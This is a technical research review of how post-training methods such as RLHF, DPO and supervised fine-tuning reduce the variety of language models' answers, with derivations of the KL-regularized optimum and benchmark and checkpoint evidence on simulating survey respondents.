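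Post-trained models normally receive text in a chat template, which marks where each message begins and ends. Binz and colleagues left the template out for their main results, but the instruction-tuned models did even worse when they included it.

The disadvantage of instruction-tuned models grew with each generation of Qwen, from d = 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the wider gap does not necessarily mean that newer assistants predict people less accurately than older ones. The comparison also excludes the largest models in the latest Qwen generations, because their base versions are not available. The most accurate model in the study was the older Qwen2.5-72B.

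#### Is it only overconfidence?

Post-trained models might do worse simply because they give too much probability to the most likely response. Suppose 60% of people choose the left of two options. A model that gives left a probability of 0.60 has an average score of 0.67. A model that gives left 0.95 has a much worse average score, 1.23, because it gives only 0.05 to the option the other 40% choose.

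Both models would still rank left as the most likely response, and both would be right 60% of the time. If greater determinism were the only change, post-training should not reduce accuracy. But Binz and colleagues found that the post-trained models were also less accurate in experiments with a fixed set of choices. Post-training must also have changed which response the models rank first. Determinism may still cause part of the disadvantage, but the test does not show how much.

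#### Personas barely help either version

Binz and colleagues also added available personal details to the transcripts, including age, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results. The effect ranged from d = −0.02, a slight worsening, to d = 0.02, a slight improvement. Base and instruction-tuned models gained equally little, even in developmental experiments, where age is known to affect behaviour.

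If post-training had destroyed an ability to use personas, the base models should have benefited from personas much more than their post-trained versions. They did not, so on these tasks post-training is not an obvious reason for the failure to portray individuals. However, the transcript already contains the participant's earlier responses. The persona may add little because these responses may reveal more about the person than age or education does. Survey questions for simulated people usually come with no such history.

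### Why the benchmarks disagree

Large post-trained models do better than their base versions in SimBench but worse in Psych-201. The main reason is probably how the researchers obtained the answers. SimBench uses the probabilities that a base model assigns to the option letters, but for a post-trained model it uses the model's written estimate of the percentage of the group that would choose each option.

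Asking a model to write out percentages tests its knowledge of a group more than its ability to answer as a member of that group. Among eight post-trained models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A model that writes the right percentages might still give the same answer every time it is told to answer as one of the respondents.

Hu and colleagues also read the option-letter probabilities of post-trained models. Every model they tested this way scored much lower than it did with written percentages, and many scored far below zero, which is worse than predicting an even split. Nearly all of the base models in these pairs scored above zero with the same method. When the method is matched, the SimBench results therefore favor base models, as the Psych-201 results do.

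The option-letter result is more relevant to silicon sampling, since each simulated respondent's answer is a draw from the model's probabilities. The written percentages suggest that a researcher who needs only the overall split can ask a large assistant to estimate it, although this produces no individual respondents to study.

The scoring rules also penalize overconfidence differently. Suppose 90% of people give one answer and 10% give another, and a model predicts 99.9% and 0.1%. The total variation distance is 0.099, so the prediction scores 75 on SimBench's basic formula. Under the logarithmic rule in Psych-201, its average score is 0.69, about the same as predicting 50% for each answer. A post-trained model that exaggerates a consensus can therefore score well on one benchmark and badly on the other with the same probabilities.

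The tasks differ too. SimBench contains many opinion surveys, whereas Psych-201 consists largely of laboratory tasks such as gambles, learning from rewards and word judgements. Even within SimBench, good results on surveys did not mean good results on choices. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2 on a set of American opinion questions but 5.5 on choices between gambles and −38.2 on the Moral Machine, which asks whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Psych-201 also includes Moral Machine data. The overall SimBench score is therefore a poor guide to performance on these tasks, but this doesn't show that base models would do better on them, because Hu and colleagues report scores by dataset only for the five best models, all post-trained.

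### When even answers are not human variety

A base model's answers can vary without reflecting differences between people. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 43 models on 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, using the common method of reading the probabilities of the option letters. Every model had a substantial bias toward or, less often, against the letter "A", and the bias was about as strong in post-trained models as in base models.

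To remove such biases, the researchers changed the order of the options and averaged the results. In their example, the question is whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. When "yes" is option A, the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. When "no" is option A, it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15. The high probability in each case mostly reflects the letter, not the answer. After each pair is rescaled to add up to 1, "yes" receives 0.88 in one order and 0.16 in the other, an average of 52%, although most people actually answer "no".

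After this correction, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question, regardless of model size. The census answers ranged from nearly even on sex to very lopsided on giving birth. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question but were not consistently closer to the census. Post-training clearly helped only among the larger models. Even GPT-4, the model closest to the census, was nearer to it than to an even split on just 6 of the 25 questions.

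The same problem can distort claims about which groups a model represents. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' answers to opinion surveys most resembled those of whichever groups were most evenly divided. Base models had seemed to represent low-income and politically moderate Americans especially well, and these groups' answers were the closest to an even split. High entropy in a base model's answers is therefore weak evidence that it has preserved human variety.

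SimBench is vulnerable to this objection because it reads option letters from base models, and Hu and colleagues describe no shuffling of the options. The objection would also partly explain its main finding. Predicting an even split gives an error of at least 0.5 when people are unanimous and no error when they divide evenly. A base model that always predicted an even split would therefore seem to become more accurate as disagreement rose, even if it knew nothing about people. The real base models' errors fell by about 0.25 as human entropy went from 0 to 1, while those of post-trained models rose by about 0.10.

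Ignorance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because most base models scored above zero, the score for an even split. Some only barely did. Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.2, so its answers contained hardly more information about people than an even split. The losses on divided questions after post-training could mean that an assistant has lost real variety, or that a base model's uninformative answers happen to match an evenly divided public.

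Murthy and colleagues had their models write colour codes or name one of two items instead of choosing option letters. They also designed their measures to detect structure behind the variation. But they had no usable answers from a base model, so their results cannot show whether base models' answers vary in the way people's do.

Psych-201 provides the best evidence against the objection. A model that always spread its probabilities evenly could not become more accurate from one generation to the next, as the Qwen base models did, and it would be unlikely to beat post-trained models at identifying the response a person gave. The base models must therefore contain information about behaviour that post-training weakens.

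That conclusion applies to experiments in which the model can read the participant's earlier responses. A base model can learn from them how people use the options and which ones this person tends to choose. A single survey question provides no such examples, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found answers close to an even split on single questions.

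## Why the training objective and preference data favour uniform answers

Comparing a base model with its assistant version can show that the answers changed, but not why. One possible reason is the goal of preference training. Even with an accurate reward model and unlimited computing time, RLHF produces a model that gives a popular answer far more probability than its share of support among raters. The preference data may add to the effect, because raters seem to favour familiar text.

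### The model that training aims for

Consider one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. The starting model gives answer y a probability of π₀(y), the trained model gives it π(y), and the reward model gives it a score of r(y). RLHF looks for the π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model from the starting model, which is zero if both models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. The penalty weight β sets how much each unit of divergence lowers the objective.

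To find the maximum, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Putting this into the first formula cancels π₀ and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π*(y)].

Training cannot change the first term. The second is β times the KL divergence of the trained model from π*, which is zero only when the two are identical. The best possible model is therefore π*, which gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same derivation. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the result as an exact identity, in which any model's J is below the maximum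 by β times its divergence from π*.

Z disappears when two answers, a and b, are compared:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × exp[(r(a) − r(b))/β].

The final odds are the starting odds times a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in reward. DPO has no separate reward model, but in theory it has the same optimum, so the formula also applies to DPO.

### From a majority to near-unanimity

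Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what this optimum implies when raters disagree. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the share p of raters who prefer a to b depends only on the difference in reward:

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r(a) − r(b))]).

A reward model that fits the raters' choices perfectly therefore has r(a) − r(b) = log[p/(1 − p)]. Substituting this into the formula for the odds gives

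final odds = starting odds × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

The table shows the probability of the majority's answer after training, if the starting model gave both answers the same probability.

| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

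At β = 1, the trained model reproduces the split in the raters' preferences. But Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become about a million to one.

The same thing happens with more than two answers, provided that one set of rewards can describe all the raters' choices. Training then multiplies each answer's starting probability by s^(1/β), where s is the share of raters who like that answer best. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, the minimum wage ends with a probability of 99.996%, and the other three options, which 45% of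 people prefer, share the remaining 0.004%.

The KL penalty preserves some variety, as "Direct Preference Optimization" says it should. Without it, the optimal model would always give the answer with the highest reward, even if only 51% of raters preferred that answer. At the usual settings, however, the penalty is too weak to keep the share of minority answers close to the share of raters who prefer them.

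Amplification is sometimes useful. Slocum and colleagues note that it works like a majority vote, which removes errors when raters disagree because some of them made mistakes. If 20% of raters mistakenly prefer a wrong date for a battle, a developer wants the model to ignore them. But the formula contains only the share p, so it treats them the same as a 20% who hold a different view on taxes.

Two assumptions limit how directly the percentages in the table apply to surveys. The first is that the rewards are on the scale that the Bradley–Terry model implies, which makes the exponent 1/β. If a developer divides all rewards by ten before training, β = 0.1 has the effect of β = 1. The second is that p, the share of raters who prefer to receive an answer from an assistant, equals the share who hold the opinion in it. These shares may differ, because someone who opposes a tax may still prefer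 a balanced reply to one that attacks it. If most raters prefer balanced replies, training amplifies that preference, and the model's usual answer may be one that few people would give about themselves.

Slocum and colleagues found some experimental support for the prediction of overconfidence. After they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO, the probabilities it assigned to its answers on two multiple-choice tests matched its accuracy less closely than before. However, those tests have correct answers, so the result concerns confidence about facts rather than the variety of opinions.

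### When the starting model outweighs the raters

The table assumes equal starting probabilities, which a real model rarely has. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) found that without this assumption, the optimum can misrepresent the raters' preferences even at β = 1 and with a perfect reward model.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer an answer recommending apples to one recommending oranges. At β = 1, training multiplies the starting model's odds of recommending apples by 7/3. If the model starts by recommending apples 90% of the time, the odds rise from 9 to 21, and it ends at 95%. If it starts at 10%, it ends at 21%. If it starts at 1%, it ends at only 2%, although most raters prefer apples.

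In the extreme case, which Xiao, Li and colleagues call preference collapse, the starting model is so lopsided that the trained model's answers barely reflect one side's preferences. This mechanism is different from the amplification of majorities. Lowering β reduces the effect of the starting model's imbalance but exaggerates the raters' majority. In the last example, lowering β to 0.1 raises apples from 2% to 98%, so the majority's preference now prevails, but almost no answers reflect the 30% of raters who prefer oranges. Adjusting β alone therefore does not generally reproduce a 70–30 division.

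To see how often starting models are this lopsided, the researchers used Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B to generate pairs of replies to prompts from a public preference dataset. The starting model's relative preference within a pair was usually close to 0 or 1, whereas the reward model's was much more even. They suggest that reply length may be responsible. A reply's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so if each word has a probability of one half, a reply ten words longer is about a thousand times less likely.

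That explanation makes preference collapse less of a concern for multiple-choice surveys, because "agree" and "disagree" are both about one word long. The milder form of the bias still applies. If a base model favours the option labelled "A", as many do, the assistant trained from it would too, unless the rewards counteracted this.

### Is the method designed to collapse?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that correctly solving the reinforcement learning problem often reduces variety. With a β of 0.001, which the paper describes as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that started with the same probability. A learned reward model could easily produce a difference that small by mistake, and training would still make the model choose the higher-scoring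 answer over the other almost every time.

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, and they keep their starting odds whatever the value of β. This is usual in training with checkable rewards, where every correct answer scores 1. A valid solution that was a hundred times less likely than the standard one before training remains a hundred times less likely afterward. *SAGE* (2026) identifies the same obstacle in mathematical reasoning, where rare lines of reasoning stay rare even when rewarded.

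"Collapse" is a misleading word for this second case, since the optimum preserves an imbalance that already existed. This is mildly reassuring for opinions, because if training rewarded all the answers to a survey question equally, the optimum would leave the odds between them unchanged.

When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which answer dominates. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common answer had a reward of 0.75, and a rarer answer, about 6.7 times less likely at the start, had a reward of 1. The two are equally likely at the optimum only if β is about 0.132. At β = 1, the common answer is about five times as likely as the rarer one, while at β = 0.01 the rarer answer is more than a billion times as likely as the common one. Both answers keep a substantial share only within a limited range of β, which differs for every pair of answers.

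The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. The optimum is varied if the rewards, starting probabilities and β happen to balance, so the objective does not force every model to collapse. However, nothing in the objective ensures this balance, and the values of β that developers usually choose make it unlikely.

### The blame placed on reverse KL

A common explanation for the loss of variety concerns the direction in which training measures divergence. The KL divergence between two distributions depends on which comes first. If π* is the target and π is the model,

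reverse KL = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π*(y)] and forward KL = Σ π*(y) log[π*(y)/π(y)].

*MaD-RL* (2026) notes that forward KL becomes infinite if the model gives no probability to an answer that the target allows, while reverse KL becomes infinite if the model gives any probability to an answer that the target rules out. Minimizing forward KL thus discourages a model from leaving answers out, and minimizing reverse KL discourages it from adding any. For this reason, researchers call forward KL "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak in a distribution.

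*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) shows that supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL to the example answers, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes reverse KL to π*. The second method may lose variety because it seeks modes. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the reverse KL in RLHF and DPO as mode-seeking, and Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame it for the loss of diversity in models trained to reason.

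GX-Chen and colleagues tested this account on a target with two separate peaks. A single bell curve cannot match this target because it has only one peak. When they fitted one, they saw the familiar pattern in which minimizing reverse KL places the curve on one peak and minimizing forward KL stretches it over both. When they instead fitted a distribution that could give each outcome any probability, minimizing KL in either direction reproduced both peaks.

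A model that chooses between five survey options is much closer to an unrestricted model than to a restricted one, because it can give each option its own probability. Whether the target is 60–40 or 99.9999–0.0001, a model that matches it exactly has a divergence of zero in either direction. For an unrestricted model, the concentration therefore comes from the target, not from the direction of the divergence.

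Reverse KL may still make collapse easier when training stops short of the optimum. Suppose the target is a 60–40 split between two answers and the model always gives the first. Its forward KL is infinite, but its reverse KL is only log(1/0.6), or 0.51. By the identity above, the model falls short of the best achievable J by 0.51β, which is 0.05 at β = 0.1 and 0.0005 at β = 0.001. An imperfect training run could easily leave such a small shortfall uncorrected. A real model is also restricted because it uses the same weights for every prompt and cannot adjust each set of answers separately.

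A developer could also reverse the direction of the penalty, the part that compares the trained model with the starting model. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this does not turn the whole procedure into the minimization of forward KL. It produces a different target,

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number larger than any reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, this formula turns an 80% majority into 96.5%, compared with 99.9999% under the usual penalty. A 55% majority becomes 81% instead of 88%. The choice of penalty thus makes a large difference to a small minority, but neither version preserves the raters' division.

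### Why a nonzero probability is not enough

The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so π* gives some probability to every answer that the starting model could give. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this correctly, but goes on to conclude that this nonzero probability rules out mode collapse to a deterministic or very narrow distribution.

That conclusion does not hold in practice, as the example of the 80% majority at β = 0.1 shows. The minority's answer has a probability of about one in a million, so if a researcher asks a thousand simulated people, the chance that even one of them gives it is about 0.1%. If the two answers are coded 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.4 among the raters and 0.001 among the simulated people, a spread ratio of about 0.002. Entropy falls from 0.72 bits to 0.00002 bits.

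*Rate or Fate?* (2026) offers a related guarantee by modelling how the share of bad answers changes during training. Without a penalty, that share eventually reaches 0 or 1, but any penalty makes it settle at a single point between them. That point can still be very close to 0 or 1, so researchers cannot tell from the guarantee alone how much variety is left.

### What happens on the way to the optimum

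The formulas describe where training would end, but actual training may stop elsewhere. GX-Chen and colleagues showed this by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce a random whole number that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and any other output earned 0.

Because the rewards were equal, the optimum should have kept the starting odds between the two numbers. Yet in all but one of the ordinary training runs, across several values of β, the model ended up giving only one. Most runs settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured, so a few presumably settled on 2. In those few, at least, the course of training must have caused the collapse, because an optimum that preserves the starting odds cannot make the less likely number the only answer.

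In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) propose a mechanism that fits this result. They analyse an idealized model whose only objective is to maximize its average reward. The model computes each answer's probability from a score. That score changes at a rate equal to the answer's current probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

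Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and wrong answers make up the other 0.5. The average reward is 0.5, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. But the score of the first rises at a rate of 0.15 and that of the second at 0.10, because the model gives the first more often. The gap in probability widens, which favours the first answer even more in the next update. The process slows as wrong answers become rare, because the average reward approaches 1 and the advantage of a correct answer approaches zero.

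Sinha and colleagues say that their equation holds with or without a KL penalty, as long as the objective remains the average reward, but a penalty changes the objective. With a penalty, there is a unique optimum in which equally rewarded answers keep their starting odds, and the penalty pulls the model back towards it. Their account is convincing for training without a penalty, and perhaps for training with one too weak to have much effect in the time available.

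Some models are trained without a penalty in at least one stage, including Olmo 3 in its last stage. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that without a penalty, every division of probability among the correct answers is equally good under the objective, including one that puts everything on a single answer. If a model accidentally loses variety in such a stage, the objective doesn't reward it for recovering that variety.

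### Raters who prefer familiar text

Rewards come from preference data, so a shared taste among raters can narrow a model's answers even when no answer is better than another. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters have such a taste, which they call typicality bias. They draw on psychological research that found people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

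As a measure of how typical an answer is, they use the logarithm of the probability that a base model gives it. They then split the reward into two parts:

r(y) = true quality of y + α log π₀(y),

where α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which cancels out.) Since exp[(α/β) log π₀(y)] equals π₀(y)^(α/β), the optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp[true quality/β].

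If two answers are equally good, only the first factor matters. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. A starting split of 60–40 has odds of 1.5, and 1.5 to the sixth power is 11.4, so the split becomes about 92–8. The effect is the same as lowering the sampling temperature to one sixth.

The bias behind this change is slight. With an α of 0.5, raters would prefer the more typical of the two answers 55% of the time. Typicality bias is thus a special case of majority amplification, in which the small majority always prefers the answer that the starting model was already more likely to give.

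#### How strong the bias is

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more typical reply was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in relative typicality raised the odds of a higher helpfulness rating by 40–50%. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates of α fell to 0.46–0.49.

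They also examined four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The models assigned a higher probability to the preferred reply in 54–62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 rather than people judged the replies in one of these datasets, so not all of these results are evidence about human taste.

Zhang and colleagues' formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, but their estimates of α use the average per token, so they do not directly support an α of about 0.5 in the formula. For a reply of 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 for the whole reply. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06 instead of 6.7, and a 60–40 split between two such replies would become 61–39 instead of 94–6.

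The two measures are the same when the answer is a single token, as many surveys require. But the estimate comes from replies to ordinary requests, and raters' preference for familiar phrasing may not extend to familiar opinions. How strongly typicality bias affects the choice between "agree" and "disagree" is unknown.

Some of the apparent bias may also be a preference for quality. HelpSteer's correctness rating does not cover everything that makes a reply good, and improbable text is often worse. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that sampling at a higher temperature makes text more incoherent but only slightly more novel. A rater who rejects an incoherent reply would appear to prefer typical text.

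When developers use models to judge other models' answers, the judges may pass on a typicality bias without making it much stronger. Earlier work cited in the same paper found that model judges prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. If training strengthened this preference, the bias would grow with each round of preference data. The paper found that post-training barely changed a model's preferences as a judge, although it made the model's own writing more predictable.

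### From one prompt to many personas

All of these results concern different answers to the same prompt, whereas the average persona effect concerns answers to different prompts, each describing another person. Each of those prompts has its own starting probabilities, rewards and optimum. Zhang and colleagues use this in their remedy, which relies on a collapsed model being able to settle on different answers when the request changes.

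Whether personas converge depends on how the rewards vary between them. Suppose that before preference training, a model agrees with a statement 30% of the time when playing a farmer and 70% of the time when playing a teacher. The table shows the optimum at β = 0.1 under three assumptions about the raters.

| Raters' preferences | Farmer agrees | Teacher agrees | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
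| Before preference training | 30% | 70% | 40 |
| 55% prefer "agree" from both personas | 76% | 95% | 18 |
| 80% prefer "agree" from both personas | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | under 0.01 |
| Raters prefer only the more typical answer for each persona (α = 0.5) | 0.6% | 99.4% | 99 |

If raters prefer the same answer from every persona, the model's answers as a farmer and as a teacher converge. Training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by the same factor for both personas, so the ratio between their odds does not change. But once both probabilities are close to 100%, no survey could detect the difference. This would produce the average persona effect, with answers centred on whatever raters like to hear from an assistant.

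If raters prefer what is typical of each persona, the farmer's and the teacher's answers move apart. The same happens to the two mirror-image groups in the earlier five-point example, which have means of 2 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Suppose the starting model reproduces their answers exactly. Raising each option's share within a group to the sixth power then reduces the standard deviation within each group to 0.42 but moves the means to 1.2 and 4.8. The spread ratio of the whole population rises from 1 to 1.32, although most of the variation within each group has disappeared. The simulated respondents resemble the exaggerated partisans in simulations of American surveys more than they resemble an average person.

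The derivations alone can't determine which pattern real training produces, because they do not include personas. The pattern depends on whether reward models favour the same opinions from every persona or answers that suit each one. The preference data in these studies also consist mainly of ordinary requests to an assistant, rather than survey questions put to a fictional farmer. For a prompt unlike any in the training data, the formula for the optimum does not predict the model's answer, which depends on how the model generalises from other prompts.

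## Which stage of training removes variety

The mathematics of preference training covers only one of the several stages an assistant goes through. Researchers can find which stage removes variety by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at the end of each stage. They give every checkpoint the same prompts, collect several answers to each prompt and score how much those answers differ. The change in score from one checkpoint to the next is the effect of the stage between them. The best evidence comes from small open models, especially the Allen Institute's Olmo family.

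These studies measure the variety of text, not of simulated people. Their prompts contain no personas, so the scores mostly reflect how much a model's answers differ when it is given the same request repeatedly. A model could lose all of this variation and still give different answers as a farmer and as a teacher. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes a model that favours one view by default from a model that can't adopt another view when told to. Scores for text variety can detect the first problem but not the second.

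### Summaries before and after RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of training stages. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries (SFT), then trained the result with RLHF. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each version. Summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning after RLHF than after SFT. A third measure, of whether sentences from different summaries imply or contradict each other, did not differ meaningfully.

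Kirk and colleagues also pooled one summary from each post to see whether the model wrote similar text about different posts. RLHF reduced this variety too, but only slightly. This is the text result closest to the average persona effect, because the outputs became more alike even though the inputs differed. The reward model's scoring cannot fully explain the reduction. When the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT version, the chosen summaries were at least as varied across posts, in wording and meaning, as ordinary SFT summaries.

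The comparison starts from the SFT model, so it doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed. Initial tests on general instructions found no meaningful difference, so the effect may also depend on the task. But Kirk and colleagues suspected that their measures, designed for short texts, worked poorly on the longer answers.

### Three lines of Olmo 3

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, starting with the base model and following it along three lines of training.

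- The Think line produces a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples, all written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards followed.
- The Instruct line produces a model that answers directly. It has the same three stages, but its SFT stage used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
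- The RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning with checkable rewards directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

Each model answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. The 15 tasks covered summarization, programming, reasoning, following instructions, story writing and conversations on contested topics.

The main measure compares meanings. A small language model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. If e_i is the embedding of answer i, scaled to length 1, the diversity of K answers is

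D = 1 − average of cos(e_i, e_j) over all pairs of answers.

A score of 0 means that all the answers have the same embedding, and a score near 1 means that they have little in common. The table shows how much each stage changed this score, as a percentage of the base model's score. The PRISM task consists of prompts on contested topics. (Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

| Line | Tasks | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
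|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | All 15 | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | All 15 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | All 15 | – | – | −7 | 93% |
| Think | PRISM | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
| Instruct | PRISM | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| RL-Zero | PRISM | – | – | −5 | 95% |

On average, SFT removed more variety than any other stage in both lines that included it. Preference training, the cause according to the mathematical arguments, removed much less in the Think line but a substantial amount in the Instruct line.

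The high figure for RL-Zero does not show that reinforcement learning preserves variety in general, because these models also stayed close to the base model in other ways. They solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. Another language model preferred their PRISM answers to the base model's only 52–63% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the final Think and Instruct models. RL-Zero may have preserved variety on contested topics mainly because it hardly changed how the model discusses them. Its rewards also came largely from automatic checks, so the result is weak evidence about RLHF.

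### Data or method

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the Think and Instruct lines to their training data. If two similar models wrote all the SFT examples, the trained model learns their narrow range of answers, and DPO has little variety left to remove. A broader set of examples leaves more variety after SFT, which DPO then reduces.

The Instruct line supports this account, although the table does not show it. Its SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Average variety had already fallen to 38% of the base level by then, and SFT on the broader examples raised it to 62%. SFT removed variety with one dataset and restored some with another, so it does not always make a model's answers more uniform.

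This comparison still can't show which feature of the data mattered. The Instruct examples came from more sources, but they also left out the written reasoning and included requests to use software tools. Retraining a very uniform model on almost any new material might also make its answers more varied. DPO removed about a tenth of the remaining variety in the Think line and more than a third in the Instruct line, but the two DPO stages used different preference pairs and started from different models. To separate the effects of data and method, researchers would have to train the same starting model on both datasets, then use the same preference pairs after each.

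According to the paper's abstract, the composition of the data determines the collapse, but the claim in the analysis is only that the two vary together. According to the discussion, data affects when variety disappears but not how little remains, because both lines finish at a similar level. This is weak evidence for a common minimum level, because the Instruct line passed through the Think line's SFT stage and the two results are therefore not independent.

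The effect of each stage also varied by task, which the averages don't show. In the Instruct line, DPO caused the largest losses on news summaries, predicting a program's output and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On PRISM, story writing and general requests, SFT caused most of the loss in both lines. The evidence from Olmo 3 therefore suggests that, for the text most like opinions, imitating example answers removes more variety than preference training does.

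Kirk and colleagues' summaries loosely fit this account. Their SFT examples came from many Reddit users, and the resulting model's wording scored close to the maximum on their measure of variety. Training on examples from many human authors may preserve variety that training on examples from two models removes, but the tasks and models differ too much for the comparison to establish this.

The written reasoning could also reduce variety, if thinking a question through leads a model to the same answer each time. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the Think models skip the reasoning. On PRISM, the final model's diversity score barely changed, from 0.091 to 0.102, so its uniformity there does not depend on the reasoning. The paper reports that variety did not recover on any task, but in its figures the score roughly doubled on the three summarization tasks. The summaries also became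 much worse, so the extra variety may be mostly errors.

### How much variety PRISM lost

The final Think and Instruct models both lost 78% of the base model's variety on PRISM, one of the largest losses in the study. Whether variety falls or rises, and by how much, depends on the measure.

| Model | Diversity of meaning | Effective number of answers | Logical diversity | Diversity of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
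| Base | 0.41 | 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.24 |
| Think, final | 0.09 | 1.6 | 1.04 | 0.74 |
| Instruct, final | 0.09 | 1.6 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The effective number of answers is 1 if all 16 answers have the same embedding and 16 if their embeddings are all unrelated. It fell from 4.6 to 1.6, but this is not independent confirmation because diversity of meaning is calculated from the same embeddings. Diversity of wording, which counts distinct sequences of words and adjusts for length, roughly tripled, so the assistants used a wider range of phrases to express much the same content.

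Logical diversity, the measure most relevant to opinions, uses a classifier to estimate whether one answer implies or contradicts another. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications. The Think model's score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04, so contradictions still outweighed implications, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different positions or mere inconsistency. The Instruct model's score fell below 1, which suggests that its answers converged in position as well as in content.

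Embeddings are an imperfect measure of opinion because they reflect an answer's subject as well as its position. Answers for and against a tax may have similar embeddings because they discuss the same tax, while an answer that changes the subject is far from both. The 78% figure therefore shows that answers on contested topics became much more alike in content, but it doesn't mean that 78% of the opinions disappeared.

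### A measure based on surprise

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured variety without embeddings. A separate base model reads several answers to the same prompt, one after another. If the answers follow a pattern, each new one should surprise it less. For answer r_k, the surprise is

a_k = −log₂ P(r_k | prompt, r₁, …, r_(k−1)) / (length of r_k in bytes).

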